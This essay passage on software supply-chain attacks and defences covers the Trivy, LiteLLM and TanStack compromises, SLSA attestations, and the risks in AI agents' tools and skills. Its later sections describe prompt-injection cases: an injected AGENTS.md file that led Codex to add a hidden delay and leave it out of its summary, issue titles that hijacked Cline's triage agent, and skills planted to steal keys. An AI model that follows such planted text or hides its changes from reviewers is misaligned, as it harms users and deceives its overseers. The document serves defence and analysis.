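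Checkmarx, which sells security-testing software, was another victim. Checkmarx (2026) dates the intrusion into its code repositories to March 19 and attributes it to the Trivy attack, though elsewhere in the same statement it calls Trivy the "likely vector". Stealing a credential doesn't alter source code, so the repositories showed no sign of trouble until March 23. That day, the attackers used their access to publish malicious build steps and editor extensions under Checkmarx's name, which customers had relied on. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, reported that the attackers had compromised all 91 tags of one build step, not just the single version mentioned in early reports.

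LiteLLM is a Python library for sending requests to language models from many different companies. On March 24, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), write that they believe the attackers got the project's publishing credentials through Trivy, which ran during LiteLLM's security scan. With those credentials, the attackers could upload packages without going through the project's repository. The company found no malicious code in the main branch of its source code, so reviewing that code would not have revealed the attack. Users trusted the name "litellm" on PyPI, and the registry accepted the uploads because they came with valid credentials.

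Checkmarx and LiteLLM both name Trivy as the source, so the contamination spread from Trivy along two separate branches. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists a domain containing Checkmarx's name among the signs of infection, and Checkmarx connects the same domain with the events of March 23. This suggests that the same attackers were involved, but neither company describes a step from Checkmarx to LiteLLM.

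A second set of malicious Checkmarx releases appeared on April 22. That evening, the password manager company Bitwarden (2026) found a malicious copy of its command-line tool on npm and linked it to the Checkmarx incident. Bitwarden reported that the attack affected the tool's distribution through npm but not its legitimate source code.

Most of these accounts come from the affected companies, which have an interest in making the damage look limited, and the accounts don't always match outside records. LiteLLM says its malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, split into the time before the first user report and the response time. PyPI's figure is probably the better one.

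### What version pinning prevents

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions, or about 780 a minute, compared with the usual rate of around 1,700 LiteLLM installations a minute. From this, PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of installations took the newest version available. The estimate assumes normal traffic that morning, and a download doesn't necessarily mean an infected machine, but many users evidently installed whichever version the registry supplied.

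Pinning a dependency means specifying its exact version in advance. This was enough to avoid the malicious LiteLLM releases, because they had new version numbers. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, was unaffected because it used pinned dependencies. Pinning a version number did not protect against the redirected Trivy tags, though, because the number stayed the same while the code behind it changed. To prevent that, a project has to pin a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content, which no longer matches if the content changes.

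A project also has to pin its transitive dependencies, the packages that its own dependencies install. LiteLLM warned that people who had never chosen to install it might have received it through an agent framework that did not pin the LiteLLM version. Developers can avoid this with a lock file, which records the exact version and fingerprint of every installed package, including transitive dependencies.

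A lock file keeps out malicious updates, but Zimmermann and colleagues point out that it also keeps out fixes until someone regenerates it. For much of the period they studied, 30 to 40% of npm packages relied on code with a publicly known, unpatched vulnerability.

PyPI recommends combining lock files with a "cooldown", a rule that makes the package manager ignore releases less than, say, three days old. Such a rule would have skipped the malicious versions of LiteLLM and of telnyx, another package hit in the same campaign, which PyPI quarantined after 3 hours and 42 minutes. A cooldown works only if somebody detects the malware during the waiting period. PyPI also advises pairing it with a vulnerability scanner so that urgent fixes don't have to wait, which adds another tool to the build.

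### Credentials in the dependency graph

A graph built from package manifests would not have shown the connection between Trivy and LiteLLM's users, because LiteLLM's code didn't need Trivy to run and users who installed LiteLLM didn't install Trivy. Zimmermann and colleagues had encountered a similar problem with a 2018 attack on eslint-scope, part of a tool that developers use to check JavaScript code. Their usual measure ignored packages needed only during development. When they counted projects that used such tools directly, eslint-scope reached more than 100,000 packages.

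Adding credentials to the graph would account for Trivy. If a tool *t* can read the publishing keys for some packages, an attacker who controls *t* can reach those packages and everything that depends on them:

Reach(*t*) = ⋃ ( {*p*} ∪ PR(*p*) ), over all packages *p* whose publishing keys *t* can read

A registry that checks only the key can't distinguish the maintainer from a thief, so a tool that can read the key has nearly the same reach as the maintainer. The same scanner can therefore be harmless or dangerous depending on where it runs. The scanner Trivy had little reach in the build of a program that nobody else uses, but in LiteLLM's build it could read the keys to a package with 15 to 20 million installations a week. Adding a scanner to make a project safer can thus expose the project's users to a new danger.

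A scanner needs permission to read code, not to publish it. Hardy's compiler also had more authority than it needed when it overwrote the billing file. Dholakia and Jaff list two causes besides the unpinned copy of Trivy: all the steps of LiteLLM's build shared one environment, and the publishing keys were always available there. The company has since begun running tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, so that a compromised scanner can't read the publishing keys.

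It is also moving to credentials that expire quickly. An ordinary PyPI token remains valid until someone revokes it, so a thief can keep using it for months. Checkmarx believes that access gained in the March attack allowed someone to publish a modified version of another of its plugins on May 9. A short-lived credential is much less useful to a thief, although an attacker who controls the publishing step itself can still use one immediately. PyPI's system for issuing such credentials also supports signed attestations, which can help users detect releases that didn't come from the project's usual build process.

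## What a signed build record proves

The attackers who uploaded malicious versions of LiteLLM had valid credentials, so PyPI could not detect that the files had bypassed the project's repository. An attestation, a signed statement about how someone produced or checked an artifact, can supply this missing information. A developer who downloads a package can compare its attestation with what she knows about the project, such as where it keeps its source code, and reject the package if it came from somewhere else.

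One format for such records comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software from tampering between source code and user.

### Reading an attestation

Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, give a sample attestation in this format for an imaginary program called my-app. Its main fields are:

| Field | Value in the sample | What it identifies |
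|---|---|---|
| Subject | my-app, with a hash starting 1d1ea25c | the finished file |
| Builder | Kettle's build service | the platform that ran the build |
| Build type | a build with Cargo, a tool for the Rust language | how to interpret the parameters |
| External parameters | a repository and its main branch | what the person who started the build asked for |
| Resolved dependencies | commit a1b2c3d4 and version 1.0.228 of the package serde | what the platform actually downloaded |
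| Metadata | January 15, 2026, 10:30 to 10:35 | this particular run |

The subject's hash ties the attestation to exact bytes. The file's name gives no such protection, because anyone can call a file my-app.

"The main branch" can mean different code on different days, so the record also includes the commit, which identifies one exact snapshot of the source code. A verifier has to check the external parameters closely, because whoever starts the build controls them. For example, an attacker could use a genuine platform to build from her own altered copy of the repository.

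The sample doesn't list the commands that ran. SLSA advises against recording them as parameters, because they change from build to build and a verifier would have nothing stable to compare them with. Projects can instead keep the commands in a file in the repository, where the commit identifies them. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) shows a real record, in an older version of the format, that identifies a file of release instructions and the commit containing it. To see the steps, a reader has to open that file at that commit.

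A signature on a build record shows who signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but the record may have been false when it was signed. On npm, the program that publishes a package also writes the package's provenance statement. According to GitHub's *Details on npm provenance*, someone can falsify the statement by changing the program's settings during the build. The registry therefore compares the statement with the signing certificate, whose details the build cannot falsify, before it accepts the package.

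The record also begins at the source code, which SLSA defines as whatever people directly wrote or reviewed. An attestation for the accounting company's product would identify the commit that contains the coding agent's change, and perhaps the invoice package. It would not include the web page, the research agent or the stored note that led to the choice of package.

### Layouts and links in in-toto

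The sample's outer structure comes from in-toto, an open-source framework for securing software supply chains. The same structure can also hold test results, code reviews or vulnerability scans. SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* describes in-toto as the general layer for expressing such information and SLSA as the layer that specifies what a build record must contain.

In-toto can also cover a whole series of steps, using two kinds of signed file. A project's owner signs a layout in advance, which lists the required steps, the keys that may be used to sign for each, and rules about which files each step takes in and produces. Whoever carries out a step then signs a link, which records the command and the hashes of the input files ("materials") and output files ("products").

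Suppose the company's layout requires a build and then a packaging step that uses the build's output. If the build's link records *h* as the hash of its output, the packaging link must list *h* among its materials. Verification fails if someone swapped the file between the two steps, or if a link is missing or signed with the wrong key. But an attacker who controls the build machine and its key can sign a correct-looking link for a malicious file.

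### Sigstore's temporary keys and public log

Long-lived signing keys carry the same risk of theft as long-lived publishing tokens. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, replaces them with keys that projects use briefly and then discard.

A build running on GitHub first requests an identity token from GitHub. According to the blog Engineer in Tokyo, the token includes which instruction file the build is following and whether it runs on GitHub's own machines. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key. The certificate expires within minutes, and the build can throw the key away after signing.

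A user may install the package months after the certificate has expired. Sigstore therefore keeps a public log, Rekor, that records when each signature entered it, so the user can check that the certificate was still valid then. Nobody can delete or change entries without being detected, so a project can also monitor the log for signatures it didn't expect. The log accepts signatures on malicious files too, so this helps only if someone is watching.

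### SLSA's build levels

SLSA grades builds by how hard it would be to forge their provenance:

| Build level | Requirement | What forgery takes, according to SLSA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists, possibly unsigned | almost nothing |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | a deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps signing keys away from the build's own steps | exploiting a weakness that is beyond most attackers |

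SLSA's *Bringing improved supply chain security to the Node.js ecosystem* (2023) describes a builder for JavaScript packages. The builder runs the build on one virtual machine (a simulated computer) and signs the provenance on another, so code in the build can't reach the signing process.

The SLSA level of a build depends on how far the verifier trusts the builder, so a user can't determine it from the attestation alone. Each verifier keeps a list of builders and the highest level at which it trusts each one. After checking the signature and the file's hash, the verifier looks up the builder in this list. In SLSA's example, one builder claims Level 3 but the verifier trusts it only up to Level 2. The verifier then compares the repository, build type and external parameters with the expected values for that package.

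The project can publish the expected values, or the verifier can take them from earlier releases. SLSA calls the second method "trust on first use". The verifier accepts the first version as it is and raises an alert if a later one has different provenance, so a malicious first version would pass. Malware that a company builds on purpose would also pass, because SLSA levels rate only the security of the build and don't cover the quality of the code or the intent of its producer.

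### Why the levels are not transitive

SLSA deliberately rates each build separately, so a Level 3 product can contain packages that have no attestation. Under the weakest-link rule, the product would instead get the lowest level of anything that went into it.

SLSA gives a practical reason for rating each component separately from its dependencies. If Level 3 required every dependency to be at Level 3, a company could not reach it until all its suppliers had, and they would have to wait for their own suppliers. Work would have to begin at the far end of the chain, with what SLSA considers the least risky component. Compilers make this even harder, because each one descends from a compiler with no provenance. With separate ratings, projects can all improve at the same time and deal with the largest risks first.

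This makes the standard much easier to adopt, but consumers who care about dependencies have to check them individually. They need to find an attestation for each direct or transitive package, match its hash to the installed file, and check that a trusted builder made the package from the right repository. A lock file is a better place to start than the product's own attestation, which may not list every package because SLSA requires only a "best effort" at listing dependencies, even at Level 3.

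Most packages will fail at the first of these checks. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) covered npm, PyPI, Crates.io (for Rust) and RubyGems (for Ruby), and found that only 2.0 to 6.6% of packages in each registry had an attestation for their latest version. At those rates, an installation of 79 packages, the npm average in 2018, would include between two and five with attestations, though popular packages may be more likely to have them.

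A company that rejects every package without an attestation could therefore install very little. According to SLSA, some exceptions are almost always necessary, but an attacker can target them. SLSA also defines a Verification Summary Attestation, in which a trusted verifier checks the evidence and signs the result so that others need only check the summary.

### Checking a build by repeating it

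A build is reproducible if the same source code, tools and instructions always produce exactly the same file. Anyone can then repeat the build and compare hashes without relying on the original build machine. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling applied a similar comparison to compilers.

A match is good evidence that nobody tampered with the build, provided the rebuilders are independent. If every rebuilder runs the same vulnerable software, an attacker can compromise them all in the same way. As with Wheeler's test, a match doesn't show that the source code or the dependencies are safe.

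Many builds don't give identical results when repeated, and the rebuilder also needs to know exactly which source code and tools the original build used. Debian, a Linux distribution, keeps this information because its own machines build the packages. On npm and PyPI, maintainers build packages wherever they like and upload the finished files.

Solarin and colleagues measured how much this matters across 34,005 packages, using an automated system that worked only from information available through the registries. The system looked for each package's source commit, rebuilt the package with standard commands and compared the result with the published file. It counted a rebuild as verified if the files were identical or differed only in details that don't affect the running code, such as timestamps or documentation.

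Between 53 and 87% of completed rebuilds passed, depending on the registry. The share of all packages verifiable this way is lower, because many never reached a completed rebuild. Finding the source commit was the main obstacle, and 14.7 to 42.4% of packages had no valid repository address. Attestations helped, mostly because the projects that use them also tend to have tidier development practices.

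Most of the mismatches came from ordinary causes such as unpinned tools, so a mismatch is weak evidence of an attack. If one package in a thousand contains tampered code and 20% of the untampered ones fail to match, someone who rebuilds a thousand packages will get about 200 false alarms for each real case.

### Attested builds in secure hardware

Arko and Asad's company, Confidential.ai, develops Kettle, which produces evidence about a build that a user can check without repeating the build. Kettle runs the build in a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor encrypts so that even the machine's administrators can't read or alter its contents through software.

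As the protected virtual machine starts, the processor hashes each piece of software that loads and adds it to a running measurement:

*m*ₖ = H( *m*ₖ₋₁ ‖ *c*ₖ )

Here H is the hash function, *c*ₖ is the hash of the *k*-th component, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The final measurement depends on everything that loaded and on the order in which it did. Kettle then fetches the source code and dependencies, checks them against their recorded hashes, runs the build and writes a provenance document. Finally, it asks the processor for a signed report that contains the measurement together with

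H(provenance document), nonce

The person who requested the build chose the nonce, a one-time number that shows the report isn't a copy of an old one. The signing key never leaves the processor, and its certificate comes from the manufacturer, AMD or Intel. A user checks the signature, confirms that the measurement belongs to a known release of Kettle, and compares the hashes of the provenance document and the finished file. She can also confirm the measurement by rebuilding Kettle's virtual machine, which is reproducible, though the programs built with Kettle don't have to be.

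If everything matches, the company that runs the build servers could not have altered the build without detection, unless it physically attacked the hardware. The user still has to trust the processor's manufacturer, and researchers have found flaws in such hardware. A backdoor in the source code still ends up in the product, as it would with a rebuild.

Hostile code in the build may be a bigger problem than Arko and Asad suggest. They claim Level 3 partly because Kettle's control program runs on a separate virtual machine. But they describe Kettle writing the provenance document inside the same virtual machine as the build, and they leave a barrier between the two for future work. A malicious dependency could not steal the processor's key, but it might be able to change the document before the processor signs its hash.

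### Mini Shai-Hulud

On May 11, 2026, attackers published malicious versions of JavaScript packages from TanStack, a popular open-source project. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a security advisory, reports that they published 84 versions of 42 packages within about six minutes. The code stole credentials from machines that installed it and used those credentials to publish infected versions of other packages. The attack, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, reached more than 170 packages, according to SLSA.

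The malicious TanStack packages had genuine attestations, which correctly listed the builder as a GitHub-hosted machine, the source as TanStack's repository, and the build instructions as the project's usual release workflow on its main branch. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers never stole an npm token. They put tampered files into a cache of files reused between builds, and the real release process later loaded them. The attackers' code then published the packages using the release process's identity. Anyone who checked the builder, the repository and the instructions would have accepted all 84 malicious versions.

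VentureBeat wrote that every malicious version had a valid SLSA Level 3 attestation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* attributed the same claim to the security company StepSecurity. SLSA replied that the signatures were valid but that the build platform did not meet Level 3, and put npm's built-in provenance at Level 2. Level 3 requires that one build cannot plant false entries in a cache that another build uses, and that a build's steps cannot reach the signing credentials. TanStack's release process met neither requirement.

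SLSA's argument that the platform never really complied is the stronger one, even though SLSA has a reputation to protect and any standards body can explain away a failure this way. Its specification explicitly bans cache poisoning at Level 3, and GitHub itself describes attestations from its machines as Level 2 by default, with an additional shared workflow needed to reach Level 3.

StepSecurity was right about the more general point. Provenance identifies the process that made a package but doesn't show that the process worked as intended, which SLSA also accepts. A Level 3 platform would have blocked this attack, but not one that used malicious source code or a malicious dependency. SLSA adds that GitHub's route to Level 3 transfers trust to whoever controls the shared workflow.

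Other checks could have caught the packages. A rebuild from the same commit on separate machines would not have used the tampered cache, so its output would have differed from the published files. SLSA also points out that both release runs ended in failure, so an alert for packages published by failed runs would have flagged them. Outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes. TanStack acknowledged that detection could have taken far longer if the malware had not accidentally broken the project's tests.

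The table lists four claims that a user might want to check about a package, and the evidence that can support each.

| Claim | Supporting evidence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who built it | A signed attestation from a recognized builder | Hostile code may have run inside the build |
| What it was built from | Provenance from an isolated builder, a matching independent rebuild, or an attested build in secure hardware | The list of dependencies may be incomplete |
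| Unchanged since the build | A hash in the signed record that matches the file | The file may have been malicious when the builder signed the record |
| Harmless | None of these mechanisms; code review, testing and malware scans can help | Reviewers and scanners miss things |

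## The packages, tools and instructions an AI agent depends on

A build record for the accounting company's product would identify the commit that added the invoice package, but the coding agent that made the commit had its own dependencies. It called tools that other people wrote and followed instructions in text files. A sentence in one of those files can change the product just as a line of code can, but package manifests rarely list such files.

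### What agents add to the dependency graph

Each of an agent's tools comes with a short description of what it does and what input it needs. The model reads these descriptions in its context window to decide which tool to call. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) divides the MCP ecosystem into hosts (the applications that people use), servers (the programs that offer tools) and registries (the places that list servers). A server can run locally on the user's own machine or remotely on someone else's.

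A skill is a set of written instructions for a kind of task, such as upgrading a library, that an agent loads when it needs them. A repository can also contain an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md, that describes the project's conventions to coding agents.

| Dependency | What the agent gets | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | text about when and how to call the tool | whoever controls the server |
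| Local MCP server | a program that relies on further packages | its maintainers and those of its packages |
| Remote MCP server | responses to its requests | whoever controls the server |
| Skill | instructions, sometimes with scripts | its author, through updates, and anyone who can edit the installed copy |
| Instruction file | standing instructions for a project | any person or program that can write to the project's folder |

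Text becomes a dependency when an agent acts on it. An agent that reads a false sentence in a package's documentation may immediately run the command it contains. An ordinary program never reads the documentation of the packages it uses, so the same sentence has no effect until a person believes it.

The effects of a skill's instructions are hard to trace. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) reports that the security company Noma argues defenders can log what goes into and out of a tool, but can only guess which instruction in a skill led to a later action. Defenders could get some evidence by running the task again without the skill.

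An agent may also choose a dependency from memory. If a developer asks for "a GitHub MCP", the model has to supply a package name, and the one it learned in training may be out of date. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes sessions in which agents installed or suggested abandoned MCP servers. In 98% of these sessions, the name appeared to come from the model's training data. Glow Labs, which did the research, looked only at sessions that involved an abandoned server, so the figure doesn't show how often agents choose one. In one session, the agent looked up the package, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

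### A package that writes instructions

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, treats AGENTS.md files as trusted context, and any program that can write to a project's folder can put one there. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test of this. The testers wrote a malicious library and a small program that used it, then asked Codex to change the greeting the program printed. During the task, the library detected that it was running in a Codex environment and wrote an AGENTS.md file with instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the delay out of any summary. Codex complied. In a comment, it also asked other AI tools not to mention the delay when they summarized the change.

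According to the summary published with NVIDIA's post, OpenAI replied that the attack adds no significant risk beyond that of a compromised dependency. This is reasonable, and NVIDIA also stresses that the attacker must already have code running in the build environment. If the product ships with the malicious library, the attacker can put the delay in the library itself without using an agent.

OpenAI's reply is less convincing for packages that developers use only for testing or building and never ship to customers. Such a package may run only in a temporary environment, and the environment in NVIDIA's test gave the agent no internet access. But the agent's edit leaves that environment as a proposed change to the product, with a description that matches the developer's request. If a reviewer accepts the change, the delay stays in the product even after the company removes the package. A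 reviewer who reads the code as well as the summary would see the extra line.

In NVIDIA's test, Codex relied on an instruction file because of its name and location, although a stranger's package had written it. One defense would be to accept an instruction file only if it matches a version that a person has reviewed and committed. The file in the test had not been committed, so this rule would have excluded it.

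The rule would not help if attackers could commit files themselves and nobody reviewed them. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes an attack of this kind. The attacker disguised a commit as a dependency update and added it to five repositories. The commit planted a malicious program and set up several developer tools, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, to run it automatically.

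### An invented package in 237 repositories

False instructions can also spread without an attacker, because language models sometimes invent package names. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced one such name, react-codeshift, which looks like a blend of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. He found that it came from an October 2025 commit that added 47 machine-written skills to a public repository. At least two of the skills included an instruction to run react-codeshift with npx, which downloads an npm package and runs it. Other developers copied the repository, one user put the skill into more than 30 repositories, and someone translated it into Japanese. By January 2026, 237 repositories referred to a package that nobody had published.

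All 237 trace back to the same commit, so together they were no better evidence that the package existed than the original mention. Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, registered the name on January 14 before an attacker could. His empty package had about 74 downloads on the first day and one to four a day over the next five days. He attributes the first day's downloads mostly to scanners and copies of the registry. He believes agents following the skills caused the later ones, because an unused package normally gets none after the first day. That is plausible, but a download count doesn't show whether an agent or a person ran the command. Eriksen reports no harm to anyone.

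If an attacker had registered the name first, a build attestation would have given little protection, because there would have been no earlier version to compare it with. The registration date would have been a more useful warning, because a package shouldn't be newer than the instructions that mention it.

### Packages and skills that attract agents

Attackers can also make a package look like a good choice for a coding agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* covers PromptMink, a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs attributes to a North Korean group. The attackers published packages that looked useful for cryptocurrency software and hid the malware in those packages' dependencies. They could then keep replacing the malicious dependencies without harming the reputation of the packages that developers saw. ReversingLabs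 counted more than 60 packages and 300 versions over seven months.

In February 2026, one of the malicious packages entered an autonomous trading agent through a commit that Anthropic's Claude Opus model reportedly co-wrote. This is weak evidence that the attackers fooled a model, because a co-written commit doesn't show whether the model or a person chose the package.

An attacker can use a skill to instruct an agent to steal data. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports on a campaign that Zenity Labs found on skills.sh, a public registry. The attackers copied existing skills under similar names, kept the copies harmless until they had many downloads, and then added instructions telling agents to gather keys and passwords and send them out. One family of skills had more than 1.7 million installs, though the number of users may be lower and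 some installs may date from before the skills became malicious.

Noma argues that skills resist this kind of switch because they are usually static files that users update by hand. That protects people who installed the harmless version and never updated it, but not new users, who may take the high download count as a sign of quality.

Public skills have problems other than infection. An audit by the security company Snyk found at least one critical security issue in 534 skills, or 13.4% of the total. Critical issues include malware and prompt injection, but also exposed passwords and keys, which may result from carelessness.

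### From a public issue to a release

The path to users of Cline, an open-source coding tool, began with a form that anyone could use to file an issue on GitHub. Cline's developers track bugs and requests through these public issues. In December 2025, they added an automated job in which Claude read and responded to each new issue. The job let Claude run commands on the build machine.

In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan found that an issue's title went directly into the model's prompt, so an attacker could write a title that got the agent to install a malicious package. Claude installed the package in every attempt Khan made on a copy of the repository.

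The triage job had no permission to change Cline's code or publish releases, but it shared a cache of files with the nightly release job. Khan showed how an attacker could use the cache to connect the two:

issue title → triage agent → shared cache → nightly release → publishing keys → users

Code running in the triage job could push the legitimate files out of the cache and replace them with tampered ones. The release job would then load the tampered files, giving the attacker access to the publishing keys. The attackers who targeted TanStack used a poisoned cache in a similar way three months after Khan published his findings.

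Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, and made it public on February 9 after several unanswered messages. According to Cline's account in *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company removed the triage job within 30 minutes of the disclosure and began replacing its keys, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On February 17, someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source assistant. That version remained available for about eight hours.

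Rizwan reports that the rest of the package was identical to the previous release, and anyone with both versions can check this. Cline's assurances about its tokens were less reliable, because on February 11 it had wrongly told Khan that all the old ones were invalid.

The intruder probably got the token through an issue title, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* points out that nobody has publicly confirmed how the theft happened. Khan presumes that the intruder exploited the same flaw. He had found failures in the nightly releases between January 31 and February 3 that suggested someone had poisoned the cache, but he was unsure whether that person had come in through the triage agent.

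Rizwan concludes that letting a model run commands while it reads untrusted input amounts to letting every GitHub user run them. This matches the rule David C passed on, under which the agent's privileges should have dropped to those of the person who opened the issue. Cline had restricted the agent's access to the repository, but the agent could still run commands and use the cache, which was enough for an attack.

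Cline now publishes its npm package with attestations and no longer uses the cache in jobs that handle publishing keys. A researcher at Endor Labs, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), advised users to watch for releases that suddenly lack an attestation. This can expose a thief who publishes from her own machine with a stolen token, but not an attacker who tampers with the release job and lets it publish, as happened at TanStack.

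### Who controls the tools

Much of the evidence on how common these problems are comes from companies that sell protection against them. One of these vendors, OX Security, analyzed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. They came from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports these results:

| Finding | Share | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| OX found a source owner | 70% | MCP servers |
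| OX found a source owner | 93% | npm packages |
| The server ran on infrastructure that its publisher controls | 67% | MCP servers |
| The server contained prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | MCP servers that OX had flagged as suspicious |

Tool poisoning means putting harmful instructions in a tool's description. The total of 542,207 covers all four groups, and the magazine doesn't give the number of MCP servers. It's also unclear whether the first three rows cover everything OX examined or only suspicious components. If they cover only suspicious ones, they may make ordinary MCP servers look worse than they are.

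When a server runs on its publisher's infrastructure, users can't verify its code. The publisher may have a public repository, but the server can run different code, as an OX researcher explains in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). The article covers a separate OX study of 15,465 listed servers at 5,095 hostnames. About 2.3% of the hostnames no longer worked, and six of these were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A buyer would receive requests from any agent that still had the old address.

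A familiar name is weak evidence of who controls a tool. Underhill (2026) reports in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* that 23 plugins in one catalog had official-looking names but belonged to unrelated accounts.

### Why pinning fails for remote tools

Pinning a package by its hash works because the user receives a file that the package manager can check against that hash. Even a local MCP server can run without this check. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a server that the security company Corelight had pinned to one exact release. Over five weeks, it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, and 23 of its 69 packages changed version. The program that started the server ignored the project's lock file and downloaded whichever dependencies were current. Corelight then installed five servers from lock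 files with recorded hashes and started them directly. Their packages stayed the same through 457 starts over two weeks.

A remote tool never arrives as a file. On call *t*, the agent has a description *d*ₜ, sends an input *x*ₜ, and receives

*y*ₜ = *f*ₜ(*x*ₜ)

Here *f*ₜ is whatever code the server runs at that moment. The agent can compare the hash of *d*ₜ with that of a description someone approved earlier, but it can't hash *f*ₜ, which it never receives. Hashing the response *y*ₜ doesn't help either, because a useful tool gives different responses to different inputs.

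Suppose the accounting company uses a remote tool to read invoices. The tool might handle a hundred test invoices correctly, then include in its next response an instruction to send the invoice to another address. Its name and description would stay the same. The server could also do this to only one customer, so other customers' good experience would be little evidence that the tool is safe.

If the publisher releases the code, the company can run its own copy and pin it as Corelight did, but it then has to install security fixes itself. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of the server's packages were already older than the versions it would otherwise have downloaded. A company can't run its own copy of a tool that relies on data only the publisher has.

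For tools that must stay remote, the host could save a hash of each approved description and ask for approval again when it changes. This would detect new instructions in the description but not new code behind it. Publishers could also sign their descriptions and responses with a key that users already know. Someone who bought an expired domain would not have the key, though a dishonest publisher could still sign a malicious response.

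Secure hardware could provide evidence of which code a remote server is running. When an agent connects, the server could send a signed measurement like the one Kettle provides for builds. The company would accept the connection only if the measurement matched a version it had reviewed. But the reviewed code might still pass along hostile text from a database or a website.

In the opinion piece *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026), a developer of agent systems, argues that the July 2026 revision of MCP moves enforcement from the protocol to the companies and developers who use it.

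A company can also limit what a tool's responses can affect. For example, the invoice tool's response could fill in an amount and a date but not influence who gets paid. To enforce this, the company needs labels that stay with the response as the agent works on it.

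## Trust labels that follow data through an agent

The software around the agent can let the invoice tool supply an amount but not a payee only if it can trace where each value came from when the payment is made. Information-flow control attaches a trust label to each piece of data as it enters, works out the label of everything made from it, and checks the labels at each sink. Ordinary code does the checking, so the result doesn't depend on whether a model recognizes an attack. The rules for combining labels come from Denning and Biba and need little change for agents, but keeping an agent useful while enforcing them is harder.

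### Labeling, joining and checking

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) gives each value a label with two parts. The integrity part is "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality part lists who may read the value. The user's request starts out trusted. Tools label what they return. For example, a web search labels its text untrusted.

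If a step reads *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, its output gets the label

ℓ(output) = ℓ(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*x*ₙ)

The join operator ⊔ combines labels, as Denning's ⊕ does. Integrity follows the weakest-link rule, and only those who may read every input may read the output. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read an invoice, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a contract, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. For a language model, the inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are everything in the context window.

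Before a consequential tool call, such as a payment or a code change, a policy test looks at the combined label:

allow *f*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) only if ℓ(*f*) ⊔ ℓ(*a*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*a*ₙ) is trusted

Here ℓ(*f*) is the label of the decision to call tool *f*, and it comes from the context in which the model made that decision. For tools that send data out, a separate test requires every recipient to be on the data's list of readers. That test alone doesn't stop prompt injection, since hostile text can still cause the call, but it limits who can receive the data.

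The table applies both rules to the web page that recommends an invoice package.

| Step | Inputs | Label of the result | Policy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent answers the developer | her question (trusted), the page (untrusted) | untrusted | none, because an answer isn't a consequential action |
| Summarizer shortens the finding | the finding (untrusted) | untrusted | none |
| Memory stores the sentence | the sentence (untrusted) | untrusted | allowed, and the label stays with the note |
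| Coding agent tries to add the package | its task (trusted), the note (untrusted) | untrusted | blocked |

The last call fails whether or not the page is trustworthy. Reading the note also blocks unrelated changes to the product, such as renaming a folder, as it would under the low-water-mark policy.

The test is only as reliable as the starting labels. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trusted, so a poisoned description would pass the test.

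### How FIDES hides untrusted text

FIDES, a design by Costa and colleagues, avoids tainting the context by hiding some data from the model. When a tool returns data whose label would change the context's label, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the surrounding code substitutes the contents just before the call.

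Suppose the coding agent retrieves the note and sees only "#note_0". It can still rename the folder, because its context remains trusted. It can also send #note_0 to a reviewer if the policy allows messages with untrusted bodies to go to trusted recipients. It can't use #note_0 as the name of a package to install.

The invoice tool can work the same way, with the amount in a variable and the payee taken from the company's own records. Someone still has to decide whether to accept an untrusted amount, since a hostile tool could add a zero.

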